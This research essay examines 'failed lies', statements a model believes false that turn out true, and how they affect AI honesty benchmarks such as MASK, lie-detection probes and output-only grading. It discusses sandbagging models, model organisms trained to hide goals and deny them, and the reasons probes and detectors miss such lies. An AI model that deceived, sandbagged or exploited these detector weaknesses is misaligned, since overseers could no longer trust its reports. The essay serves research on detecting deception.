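Dougherty describes two ways that lying and dishonesty could be related. If lying is only one kind of dishonesty, a dishonest statement that happens to be true could be an "insincerity" rather than a lie. If lying is the same thing as being dishonest in a direct statement, every dishonest direct statement is a lie, and every lie is dishonest. An objectivist who accepted this second view would have to say that a failed lie isn't even dishonest, which makes the first view more attractive to objectivists.

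In his main argument, Dougherty challenges the idea that honesty depends only on the speaker's state of mind. He compares honesty with belief. Believing something means taking it to be true, so a false belief falls short of what belief aims at. Similarly, an honest speaker intends to say what is true. Someone who honestly says that Girish was playing the trumpet at 10pm falls short of that aim if he didn't play. Dougherty concludes that a false statement can be honest but not ideally honest.

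A subjectivist might object that honest speakers aim only to express what they believe. Dougherty replies that they can't aim to do this without also aiming to state the truth, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. Even someone who says "I believe that Frida is innocent" is trying to state a truth about their own mind. He adds that we value honesty largely because it lets us learn about the world from other people, which requires their statements to be true.

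He also answers people who say they were "completely honest" even though they turned out to be wrong. He says they were as honest as they could be, but not as honest as it is possible to be. He compares them to a man who avoids buying unhealthy food by staying out of the shop. The man may be using all the self-control he has, but with ideal self-control he could go in and resist.

The argument shows that an honest speaker who is mistaken has failed at something, but it is less clear that he has failed at honesty. The football referee from earlier passes on his linesmen's mistake in good faith. Only the linesmen's report needs correcting, and a better report would improve his accuracy without changing his sincerity. Dougherty would say that the better report makes the referee capable of a more honest act. Dougherty's ideal requires at least that statement, belief and fact all agree, which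 in the terms used here is honesty together with accuracy.

The difference matters for testing AI systems, because a model could come closer to Dougherty's ideal simply by learning more facts. Ren and colleagues measured honesty and accuracy separately. Across 27 models, computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. A single score combining the two measures could have hidden the lower honesty.

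Even on Dougherty's account, being true does not make a failed lie honest, because an honest act must aim at the truth and the speaker was aiming at a falsehood.

### Definitions in AI research

AI papers disagree about failed lies as well. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues define lying as

making a statement S where S ≠ B, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe that S is true.

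This definition does not include the fact T, and the paper's scoring uses T only to measure accuracy. Human writers built the intent to mislead into the test scenarios, and the scoring does not check for it separately. The paper is less consistent in its wording than in its formula, since it also describes lying as knowingly stating falsehoods.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, define lying in *Did you lie?* as making a false statement while believing it to be false. This is narrower than the MASK definition because it excludes failed lies, and wider because it doesn't require an intent to deceive. They call their definition common and cite MASK as an example, although MASK's formal definition doesn't require the statement to be false.

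The difference has little effect on their tests. For one set, they kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. If the model's belief is correct, any answer that contradicts it is false, so the two definitions give the same result. In another test, they trained a model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny having any information about the user's gender. That denial is about the model's own beliefs, so it is false if the model believes the user is a woman, whatever the user's actual gender.

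The definitions give different results when a model is mistaken about the subject of its lie. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, has a mistaken belief about 20 of them, and tries to deceive the questioner every time by saying the opposite of what it believes. It tells 100 lies by MASK's definition but only 80 by Cooney and colleagues', because the other 20 answers are true.

Definitions of deception differ over whether it has to succeed. A 2024 survey by Peter Park and co-authors describes deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, which requires someone to end up with a false belief. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, who studied a simulated trading agent that hid its insider trading, define strategic deception as an attempt to cause false beliefs systematically.

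These definitions give different results in the earlier example of the chief executive. The model tries to mislead callers by naming the deputy as chief executive, but the deputy has in fact taken over.

| Definition | What it requires | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective view | An assertion believed false | Lie |
| Objective view | An assertion believed false that is false | Not a lie |
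| Ren and colleagues | A statement contrary to belief, made to be believed | Lie |
| Cooney and colleagues | A false statement believed false | Not a lie |
| *Truthful AI* | A false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit | Not a lie |
| Honesty as agreement of S with B | A statement that matches the belief | Dishonest |
| Deception as a result | A false belief in someone else | Usually not deception |
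| Deception as an attempt | An attempt to cause a false belief | Deception |

The entry for deception as a result includes the word "usually" because a failed lie can still cause a false belief. A caller who trusts the model learns the truth about the company but may wrongly think that the model believes what it said. A caller who distrusts the model may reject its true statement and conclude that the deputy is not in charge.

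The choice of definition also affects how researchers should score a lie detector. Turri and Turri pointed out that a brain scan might one day show that a man believes his associate is in Paris, but it could never show whether she is there. They suggested that lie detectors are really dishonesty detectors. That description also fits a truth probe that reads a model's beliefs. If the probe flags the model's answer about the deputy, it has detected a lie on the subjective view. On the objective view the flag is a false alarm, even though the probe read the model's belief correctly and the model was trying to deceive the caller.

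## What happens when a model tries to deceive but is wrong about the facts?

A failed lie requires a false belief, a reason to mislead someone, and a statement that contradicts the belief. In the chief executive example, an operator instructs the model to mislead callers, so it names the deputy instead of the person it believes is chief executive. The answer is true because the deputy has since taken over the job, which the model doesn't know. If the model had known, the same instruction would have led it to say something false. Without the instruction, it would have named the former chief executive and made an honest mistake.

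*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, treats a lie as successful if the listener believes it. By that definition, a statement that the model thinks is false but is actually true still succeeds as a lie if the caller believes it, though it leaves the caller better informed.

### How often a lie turns out to be true

Suppose a model believes a wrong answer to a question with *k* options, only one of which is right. If it lies by picking at random, with equal probability, from the *k* − 1 options it doesn't believe, it gives the right answer with probability 1/(*k* − 1). This probability is 1 for a yes-or-no question and 1/3 for a question with four options.

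Now let *l* be the share of questions on which the model lies, and *a* the share on which its belief is correct. If it lies equally often whether its belief is right or wrong, the share of questions that produce a failed lie is

*l*(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, with *l* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9. It tells 300 lies, and its belief about the answer is wrong for 30 of them. About 10 of those 30 lies happen to give the correct answer. The other 20 are false even though the model's belief was also wrong. If the questions were yes-or-no, all 30 would be true.

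The independence assumption can fail in either direction. If the model lied on 60% of the questions it was wrong about, instead of 30%, the 10 failed lies would become 20. But if it lied only about facts stated in its instructions, it would rarely be wrong about them, so it would tell almost no failed lies.

A model is also unlikely to choose evenly among the answers it believes are false. A liar who wants to be believed chooses a plausible alternative, and when the model holds a popular misconception, the most plausible alternative may be the truth. If the model always gave its second choice, and the truth was its second choice in 60% of the cases where it was mistaken, the 1,000 questions would produce 18 failed lies.

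If a model is right about 99% of yes-or-no questions, and is just as likely to be wrong when it lies as when it doesn't, about 1 in 100 of its lies will happen to be true. The share should be higher for recent events, where its beliefs are more often out of date, and much lower for questions with many possible answers, such as the year a bridge opened.

### Deliberate wrong answers that are right

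A model may also give wrong answers on purpose so that its examiners underestimate it, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this on every question of a multiple-choice test, its expected score is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). With four options (*k* = 4) and correct beliefs about 70% of the answers (*a* = 0.7), it will score 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The examiner credits it with that 10%, though it would have got those questions wrong if it had tried.

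A model whose beliefs are no better than chance scores at chance on average, whether it sandbags or not. If its beliefs are worse than chance, sandbagging raises its score. On a set of yes-or-no questions about popular misconceptions, a model that believed the right answer to 40% of them would score 60% by always saying the opposite of what it believed.

On open-ended problems, giving the right answer by mistake takes more of a coincidence. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and mistakenly gets 398. It then adds 10 to make the answer wrong and reports 408, which is correct.

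Cooney and colleagues trained models to underperform on maths questions in English but answer normally in other languages. Comparing answers across languages could reveal when a model was accidentally right. If one of these models got a question right in English and wrong in Spanish, it might have tried to give a wrong answer in English and given the correct one by mistake, although ordinary inconsistency could produce the same pattern.

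### Why lie-detection datasets leave these cases out

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples where they know the model is lying. The easiest way to get them is to use facts the model knows, but this excludes every case where the model's belief is wrong.

Cooney and colleagues built Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 examples, from 64 prompts that encourage honesty, 64 that encourage lying, and the trivia questions mentioned earlier, all of which the model could answer correctly. They applied a similar filter to the training data for two of the detectors they tested, so those detectors also learned from lies about things the model could get right.

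Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says by default, as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. That definition would include failed lies, but their filter excluded them. They wanted to test whether detectors could recover knowledge that the model had, so they sampled five default answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers disagreed with the facts.

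Such filters make sense because a model that gives a wrong answer under a neutral prompt and the right one when told to lie may have told a failed lie, but it may also have changed which answer it treats as correct.

A newer study, *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), might include some of these cases. The researchers try to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes are false, and note that such a statement can be true. One of their tests uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. They kept a question if the model chose the same option in all ten neutral trials, then told the model that the answer key marked a different option as correct. They describe no check that the model's original answers were right, so some of the options it believed were false may have been true.

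If the model consistently chose a wrong option and the false-looking hint happened to name the right one, following the hint would give a true answer that contradicted the model's earlier belief. Such cases are probably rare. With 600 questions, consistent answers that were right 95% of the time, and hints spread evenly over the other three options, there would be about 10. Some of those might not be lies, because the model could have trusted the answer key and changed its belief.

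Even these cases would reveal little about how the detector treats failed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, inserted the reply "Yes", and applied the detector to that reply. If the key changed the answer, the reply is false, whether or not the new answer is correct.

Another test used politically sensitive questions that some models developed in China answer falsely. A separate AI model labeled the answers by whether they contained falsehoods, so a failed lie would count as honest.

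Some failed lies may have entered these datasets by accident, through the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a belief about the user's gender. In one transcript from Hollinsworth and colleagues, the model reasons that the user is male but replies, "I do not have any prior knowledge of your gender." The reply is false as a claim about what the model believes. But the model's assumption came from training, not from evidence about this user, so the model arguably doesn't know the user's gender. On that reading, it tries to deceive the user about what it knows but tells the truth.

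### What each detector should do with a failed lie

The detectors use different evidence, so they should not all give the same result.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Ordinary lie | Failed lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Whether the statement matches the facts | Flag | Pass |
| Truth probe that tracks belief | Whether the model represents the statement as true | Flag | Flag |
| Probe for deceptive intent | Signs of an aim to mislead | Flag | Flag |
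| Follow-up question: "Did you lie?" | What the model says about its own answer | Flag if it admits lying | Flag if it admits lying |
| Reader of the chain of thought | A written plan to mislead | Flag | Flag, unless it also requires a false statement |

A truth probe may have learned to track correctness instead of belief. Its result then depends on whether the activations contain the right answer in some form. In the chief executive example, they contain no record of the change because it happened after training, so this probe would probably flag the deputy's name too. If the model held a popular misconception but its activations also carried signs of the right answer, the probe might not flag the failed lie.

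A follow-up question about the facts can mislead the tester. Suppose the tester starts a new conversation and neutrally asks the model who runs the company. The model names the former chief executive, which contradicts what it told the caller. A tester who assumes the model knows the right answer will conclude that it was honest with the caller and is lying now.

The model's chain of thought could show that it was trying to deceive if it wrote there that the old chief executive was still in charge and that the caller should hear another name. But a judge that knew the deputy was the right answer might decide that nobody had lied. That decision would be correct under Cooney and colleagues' definition, so researchers need to tell the judge which definition to apply.

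Without the chain of thought, a judge may rely on how plausible the text is. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) had language models judge human writing, including texts that counted as deceptive because of what their writers believed. A Mistral model often judged personal convictions to be truthful and gave factual accuracy as a reason for accepting deceptive texts. It tried to assess the writers' intent but had no reliable basis for it. A failed lie should be especially hard for such a judge to detect, since checking the facts would confirm the statement.

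### How well the detectors work on ordinary lies

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies told by 13 "model organisms", models given a deliberate flaw for study. The researchers had trained these 13 to behave in some hidden way and deny it when asked. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it passes, so guessing would give 0.5.

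| Detector | How it works | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Reads activations during the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Asks whether the model lied and reads activations at its yes-or-no answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers | 0.85 | 0.50 |

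These figures are medians. A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the whole conversation including the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers acknowledge that their selection of responses favoured this detector, because they had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the trained models' chains of thought and had removed any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

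Part of the drop came from the cut-off, which the researchers set so that each of the other three detectors would flag about 1% of ordinary conversations. The Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, but too few of those lies scored above the cut-off.

The three detectors also failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt to produce the same hidden assumptions about gender, the Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its later drop. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly even on the prompted version, so this style of lie was already hard for them without the training.

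Probes have since improved. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations in which statements either contradicted or agreed with something established earlier. They tested these probes on seven of the same kinds of model organism and one of their own. With the chain of thought removed, their main probe's AUC was between 0.90 and nearly 1 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the maths sandbagger. With a cut-off that flagged at most 2% of honest answers, it caught a median of 40% of the lies.

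A much simpler measure matched the probe's median AUC of 0.91. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On the gender models, whose denials may be failed lies, this measure scored 0.97 and 0.96. If they are, a detector can pick up a failed lie as readily as an ordinary one, but the evidence is limited to a few models with one kind of denial.

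The eighth organism comes closer to a test of failed lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users, and to deny having this goal. The denial is a lie when told to business customers but true when told to free users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and only 2% of the true ones. But the goal and the model's belief about it change together, so the result doesn't show which of them the probe detects. Testing a model that wrongly believed it had a hidden goal, and denied it, would separate the two.

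### Probes that follow the instruction

Some probes respond to something other than the facts or the model's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated these answers from the models' normal ones, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the character's instructions appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the researchers used the same instructions for true and false answers, the AUC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

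Another test asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it. On questions like this, nearly all the earlier probes scored the false answers as more truthful, which suggests they were tracking compliance with the instructions. The researchers trained a new probe on examples where following the instructions meant giving a wrong answer. It had an AUC of about 0.98 on the characters and 1.00 on the formatting test, but they had designed its training data for this kind of problem.

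*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either the true value or the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank the true values in reverse.

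In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival ones, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds had an AUC of 1.00, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had lost or hidden the true value.

The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt. When the model had to infer the value, none of the versions he tested lied reliably. His results show what a probe can read and don't establish what the model believes.

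A failed lie would make the difference between these probes harder to notice. Suppose the prompt wrongly gives a value as 1 when it is really 0, and the model, intending to lie, tells a rival that it is 0. A probe for the value the model was given would return 1, revealing that the model's statement contradicts what it was told. A probe for the expected answer would return 0, which matches both the statement and the fact, so a tester might conclude that this probe had correctly found an honest answer.

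### Why it is hard to verify that a model is lying

The results above depend on labelling the lies correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack reliably labelled examples of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause false beliefs.

The argument starts from how people usually work out what someone is thinking. If we know any two of someone's belief, desire and action, we can often infer the third. For example, a dog that wants food and goes to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we see only the action, usually a piece of text, and have to guess both the belief and the desire.

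Text that looks deceptive can have several innocent explanations. A model trained to answer wrongly when the user is called Alice may have learned to do so automatically, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model that plays a lying character may be writing fiction. In one test of whether models give wrong answers to someone who claims to be making a bioweapon, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

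A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it was less persistent. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

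Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying a model's belief is circular. Anyone who shows that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that are detectable in at least some setting, such as the chain of thought.

The maths sandbagger denies underperforming, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught only 5% of those denials. The researchers suspect that the model did not believe it was underperforming, which would make its denials honest. When they put an example of its bad maths earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the model now believed it was underperforming. But they had trained the probe mainly on statements that contradict earlier text, and the model's denials now contradicted the example.

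Failed lies are even harder to verify than ordinary ones. Researchers often suspect an ordinary lie because the statement is false, but a failed lie looks like a correct answer. To confirm a failed lie, they have to show that the model held a false belief, still held it while answering, and was trying to mislead someone.

### An experiment that would create failed lies

A short literature search found no experiment that creates failed lies on purpose. Smith and colleagues came closest by suggesting that researchers might train models to "believe false things, and also lie about them", but they did not try it. The methods for doing this exist, and the rest of this section sketches how they could be combined.

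Researchers would start with facts the model doesn't know. If they implanted a false baking temperature and the model then gave the right one, its original knowledge might have resurfaced. The opening date of a small-town bridge avoids this problem. Suppose the bridge opened in 1911 and the model has no settled belief about the date. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents that give the year as 1908 and another on documents that give 1911.

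Slocum and colleagues found that a model usually came to believe an implanted claim even when the training documents carried a warning that they were false, but not when it was trained to pretend that the claim was true. Researchers running this experiment should therefore keep any training in deception separate from the documents that implant the belief about the bridge.

Before testing any lies, researchers would check that each copy of the model used its date for the bridge's opening consistently, defended it when challenged and relied on it in other tasks. They would then ask each copy whether the bridge opened before 1910, with and without a reason to mislead the person asking.

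| What the model believes | No reason to mislead | Reason to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1908 (false) | "Yes": honest mistake | "No": failed lie |
| The bridge opened in 1911 (true) | "No": honest and true | "Yes": ordinary lie |

A fact-checker should flag both "Yes" answers. A detector that tracks belief should flag both answers in the right-hand column, but so would a detector that merely reacted to the instruction to mislead. To rule that out, the researchers could insert the opposite answer under the same instruction, as von Klinski and colleagues did with their characters. A detector that tracks belief should not flag the inserted answer.

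Researchers would also need to check that the supposed failed lie was an attempt to deceive. If they gave the first copy of the model the correct date and repeated the question, a model trying to mislead should switch from "No" to "Yes". A model that had said "No" because it already knew the right date or habitually contradicts people would keep its answer.

Implanting false beliefs would also produce far more failed lies than waiting for the model to make mistakes. If the researchers could verify that the model held the false belief for 160 of 200 facts, and it lied about 75% of those, they would have 120 failed lies. A model with false beliefs about 5% of 200 yes-or-no questions, lying equally often, would produce only seven or eight.

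A test in which the model also takes actions could provide better evidence of belief. Suppose an AI agent manages a warehouse and reads an outdated record that lists the warehouse as empty. The agent orders new stock but tells a competitor that the warehouse is full, which happens to be true. The order shows that the agent was acting on the record when it told the competitor the opposite. The agent could still be playing a role, so researchers would also need to test whether changing the record changed what it told the competitor.

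## Why does grading outputs alone count these cases as successes?

Testing the warehouse agent for a failed lie requires a record of what the agent believed. Most tests of language models lack this record and use output-only grading, which compares only each statement with the correct answer (S with T). A lucky guess, a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, a true answer that a probe contradicts and a failed lie all match the correct answer, so each gets the same score as a truth that the model believes on good grounds.

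Asking more questions doesn't show whether a model is honest. For any list of answers, an honest model could believe all of them, while another model could believe the opposite on some questions and lie about them. Any score computed only from the answers and the answer key would be the same for both models.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. System A never lies, and 82% of its beliefs are correct. For System B, 90% of its beliefs are correct, but it lies on a random 10% of the questions by saying the opposite of what it believes.

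| | Belief correct | Belief wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A, honest | 820 true answers | 180 false answers |
| System B, honest | 810 true answers | 90 false answers |
| System B, lying | 90 false answers | 10 true answers (failed lies) |

Both systems score 820. If lies (share *l*) are again independent of correct beliefs (share *a*), the expected share of true answers is

*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*l*.

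The first term is the share of honest truths and the second is the share of failed lies. A tester who knows only the total has one equation with two unknowns. A system that knows every answer and lies on 18% of the questions would also score 820. So would a system that is right about only 18% of the questions and always lies.

A and B would score differently if their knowledge or B's incentive to lie changed. If both systems learned all the correct answers, A would score 1,000 and B would score 900. B would gain 90 points by correcting its honest errors but lose the 10 it had earned from failed lies, because those lies would now be false. If an operator instead gave B a reason to lie on half of the questions, its expected score would fall to 500, while A would still score 820.

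### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Output-only grading also affects how often models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing earns more on average than answering "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. The paper proves that this holds whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

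"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which a model is asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knows. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date would be right about once in 365 tries, so under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than not answering.

Suppose two models reliably answer the same 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 300 and scores 700. The second guesses on those 300, gets 10% right, and scores 730. The second model ranks higher because of 30 lucky guesses, although it also makes 270 false statements that the first avoids.

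Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its criteria an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. Several of the ten use language models as graders, and these graders can mark a wrong bluff as correct.

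They argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because developers optimise them for tests like these. They support this with a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

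*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The correction for guessing corresponds to *t* = 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options, so a blind guess neither gains nor loses on average.

With a penalty of 1 point, the model that guessed would score 730 − 270 = 460, and the one that admitted ignorance would still score 700. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in their instructions. If testers don't state the threshold, a model cautious enough for one penalty may be too cautious for another.

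One evaluation in use in 2026 does penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions across 42 topics, with scores from −100 to 100. A score of zero means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Refusing to answer carries no penalty, so the scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

In the October 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the penalty for wrong answers changes which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 to Claude's 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini's published error rate implies that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. If the answers stayed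 the same, any penalty above roughly half a point per error would put Gemini ahead.

Few other tests seem to have followed. Artificial Analysis lists more than 30 evaluations, and AA-Omniscience is the only one whose description mentions a penalty for wrong answers but none for refusals. The list still includes versions of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, all of which Kalai and colleagues classed as right-or-wrong tests. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark on the list, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This checks the output more strictly but does not reward a model for answering "I don't know."

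Penalties for wrong answers discourage lucky guesses but do nothing about failed lies. Systems A and B both answer every question, so each would score 820 − 180 = 640 with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

### A test that compares statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark compares a model's statements with its beliefs using only its behaviour. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples and released 1,000 of them. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false about it. For the poverty rate, the prompt might be a request for a press statement on behalf of an official who claims to have nearly ended poverty.

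To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers disagree, or the model says it doesn't know, they record "no belief". They also avoid pressure prompts that claim to present new evidence, because these could change the model's belief instead of tempting it to lie.

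A language model extracts each response's answer to the proposition, and a program compares the results. Vague statements such as "some people say" count as evasive. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive responses.

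| What happens under pressure | Honesty label | Accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| States a correct belief | Honest | Accurate |
| States a mistaken belief | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Contradicts a correct belief | Lie | Accurate |
| Contradicts a mistaken belief | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Avoids a clear statement | Evasive | Depends on the belief |
| Gave inconsistent answers when not under pressure | No belief, not counted as a lie | No belief |

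A lucky guess under pressure would usually fall in the last row, because a model that is guessing tends to change its answer. MASK doesn't examine the model's reasoning, so it counts a correct answer that the model gives consistently as honest and accurate, even if the reasoning behind it is unsound.

MASK relies on the model being honest when nobody pressures it. If training has taught a model to give the same false answer in every setting, MASK will record that answer as the model's belief and classify the model as honest but inaccurate.

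### Failed lies in MASK

A failed lie belongs in the fourth row, where the model contradicts a mistaken belief. Every statement in that row is true if the proposition is yes-or-no, but most are probably false if it is numerical. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 8% and claims it was 3% has lied without accidentally telling the truth.

Ren and colleagues do not report how many cases fall in that row, or how many lies were true. They publish only separate totals for lies and accuracy. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and had an accurate belief in 78.6%, so its failed lies could make up anywhere from 0% to 21.4% of the examples. Anyone who reruns the public examples could count them by checking which lies match the correct answer.

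The actual share of failed lies is probably close to zero, because the pressure prompts push models towards falsehoods. A model that believes the poverty rate was below 5% can write the official's false statement without contradicting its belief. To tell a failed lie, it would have to resist the pressure and state a truth it thinks is false.

This design can also make a badly informed model look honest. If a model believes the falsehood that the prompt asks for, MASK counts its statement as honest, while a better-informed model that writes the same statement is lying. This could partly explain the earlier finding that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest.

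The honesty score also favours models without settled beliefs, because it counts everything except a lie as a success. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 86.9% because it lied in only 13.1% of cases, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest in 47.6% of cases but scored 73.4% because it lied in 26.6%. Among cases where the model was either explicitly honest or lied, Claude was honest 64% of the time and Llama 51%.

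When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where the model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and computing power was still negative but weaker. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. The evidence is therefore better for their claim that larger models are not more honest than for the claim that they are less honest.

### Newer MASK scores

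Scores published since then vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The report defines the honesty score as the proportion of honest responses, so its figures may not be comparable with the 2025 scores, where evasion also counted as a success.

A model's honesty can also change without any new knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a score of 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, close to the 55.1% implied by Ren and colleagues' figures. Adjusting the model's activations while it answered raised the score to as much as 81.2%. The improvement was smaller on prompts to invent statistics.

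*Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK's public examples on 12 models that process both images and text, and compared their honesty scores with how often each model won as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won at a roughly average rate as impostors. The study found no statistically significant relationship across the 12 models, but with so few models it could easily have missed a moderate one.

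These results are too few, and their definitions vary too much, to show whether the 2025 trend still holds. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication project, notes that developers have reported MASK results for only a few of the newer leading models.

MASK is also more useful for comparing models than for identifying individual lies. Smith and colleagues had a language model read whole MASK conversations, and it often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. MASK checks only one proposition per example, so a model can state that proposition honestly and lie about something else. These labelling errors matter less when researchers compare models, because large differences should still be visible.

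### The case for grading outputs

Someone who asks when the last train leaves needs the right time, whatever the model believes. On questions like those in the test, asked under the same conditions, Systems A and B will give a user true answers equally often. Measuring belief would take extra work and add another source of error without changing that result.

Defenders of output grading can also argue that a larger test reduces random variation in the score. With 1,000 questions and a true rate of 82%, chance usually moves the score by no more than about 2.4 percentage points. A larger test does not remove the points earned by guessing, but the ranking of competing models will still be right if they all guess in the same way. Questions that are hard to guess, such as those asking for an exact year, remove most of the unearned points.

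Varied questions are good at exposing unsound methods. A model that simplified fractions by striking out shared digits would do badly on a test with many different fractions, even if the grader never read its reasoning.

Output grading also penalises most lies. System B has a 90% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly if it states its belief, and a 10% chance if it contradicts that belief, so each lie lowers its expected score by 0.8 points. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version of B would tend to select versions that lied less, without measuring their beliefs. Lying would raise the expected score only if a model's beliefs were worse than chance.

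An average score can still hide lies that are concentrated in one subject. Suppose all 100 of System B's lies concerned one company's products. Its overall score would still be 820, but a customer who asked about those products would get a true answer only 10% of the time. Scoring each subject separately would reveal this only if the test covered those products and gave the system the same reason to lie.

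### When honest and truthful answers coincide

For some systems, grading truth amounts to grading honesty. The proof by Friedl and colleagues that honest and truthful answers can coincide depends on three conditions:

- **Enough information:** what the agent observes leaves only one possible answer.
- **Enough capability:** under any change in circumstances, the agent's choices earn nearly as much reward as the best possible choices.
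- **A suitable environment:** the best choices depend on the circumstances, and the agent's answer affects its reward directly, not by changing something else in the world.

They also assume that the agent is never mistaken about its observations and that the agent and its developers use the same variables to describe the world. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" such environments.

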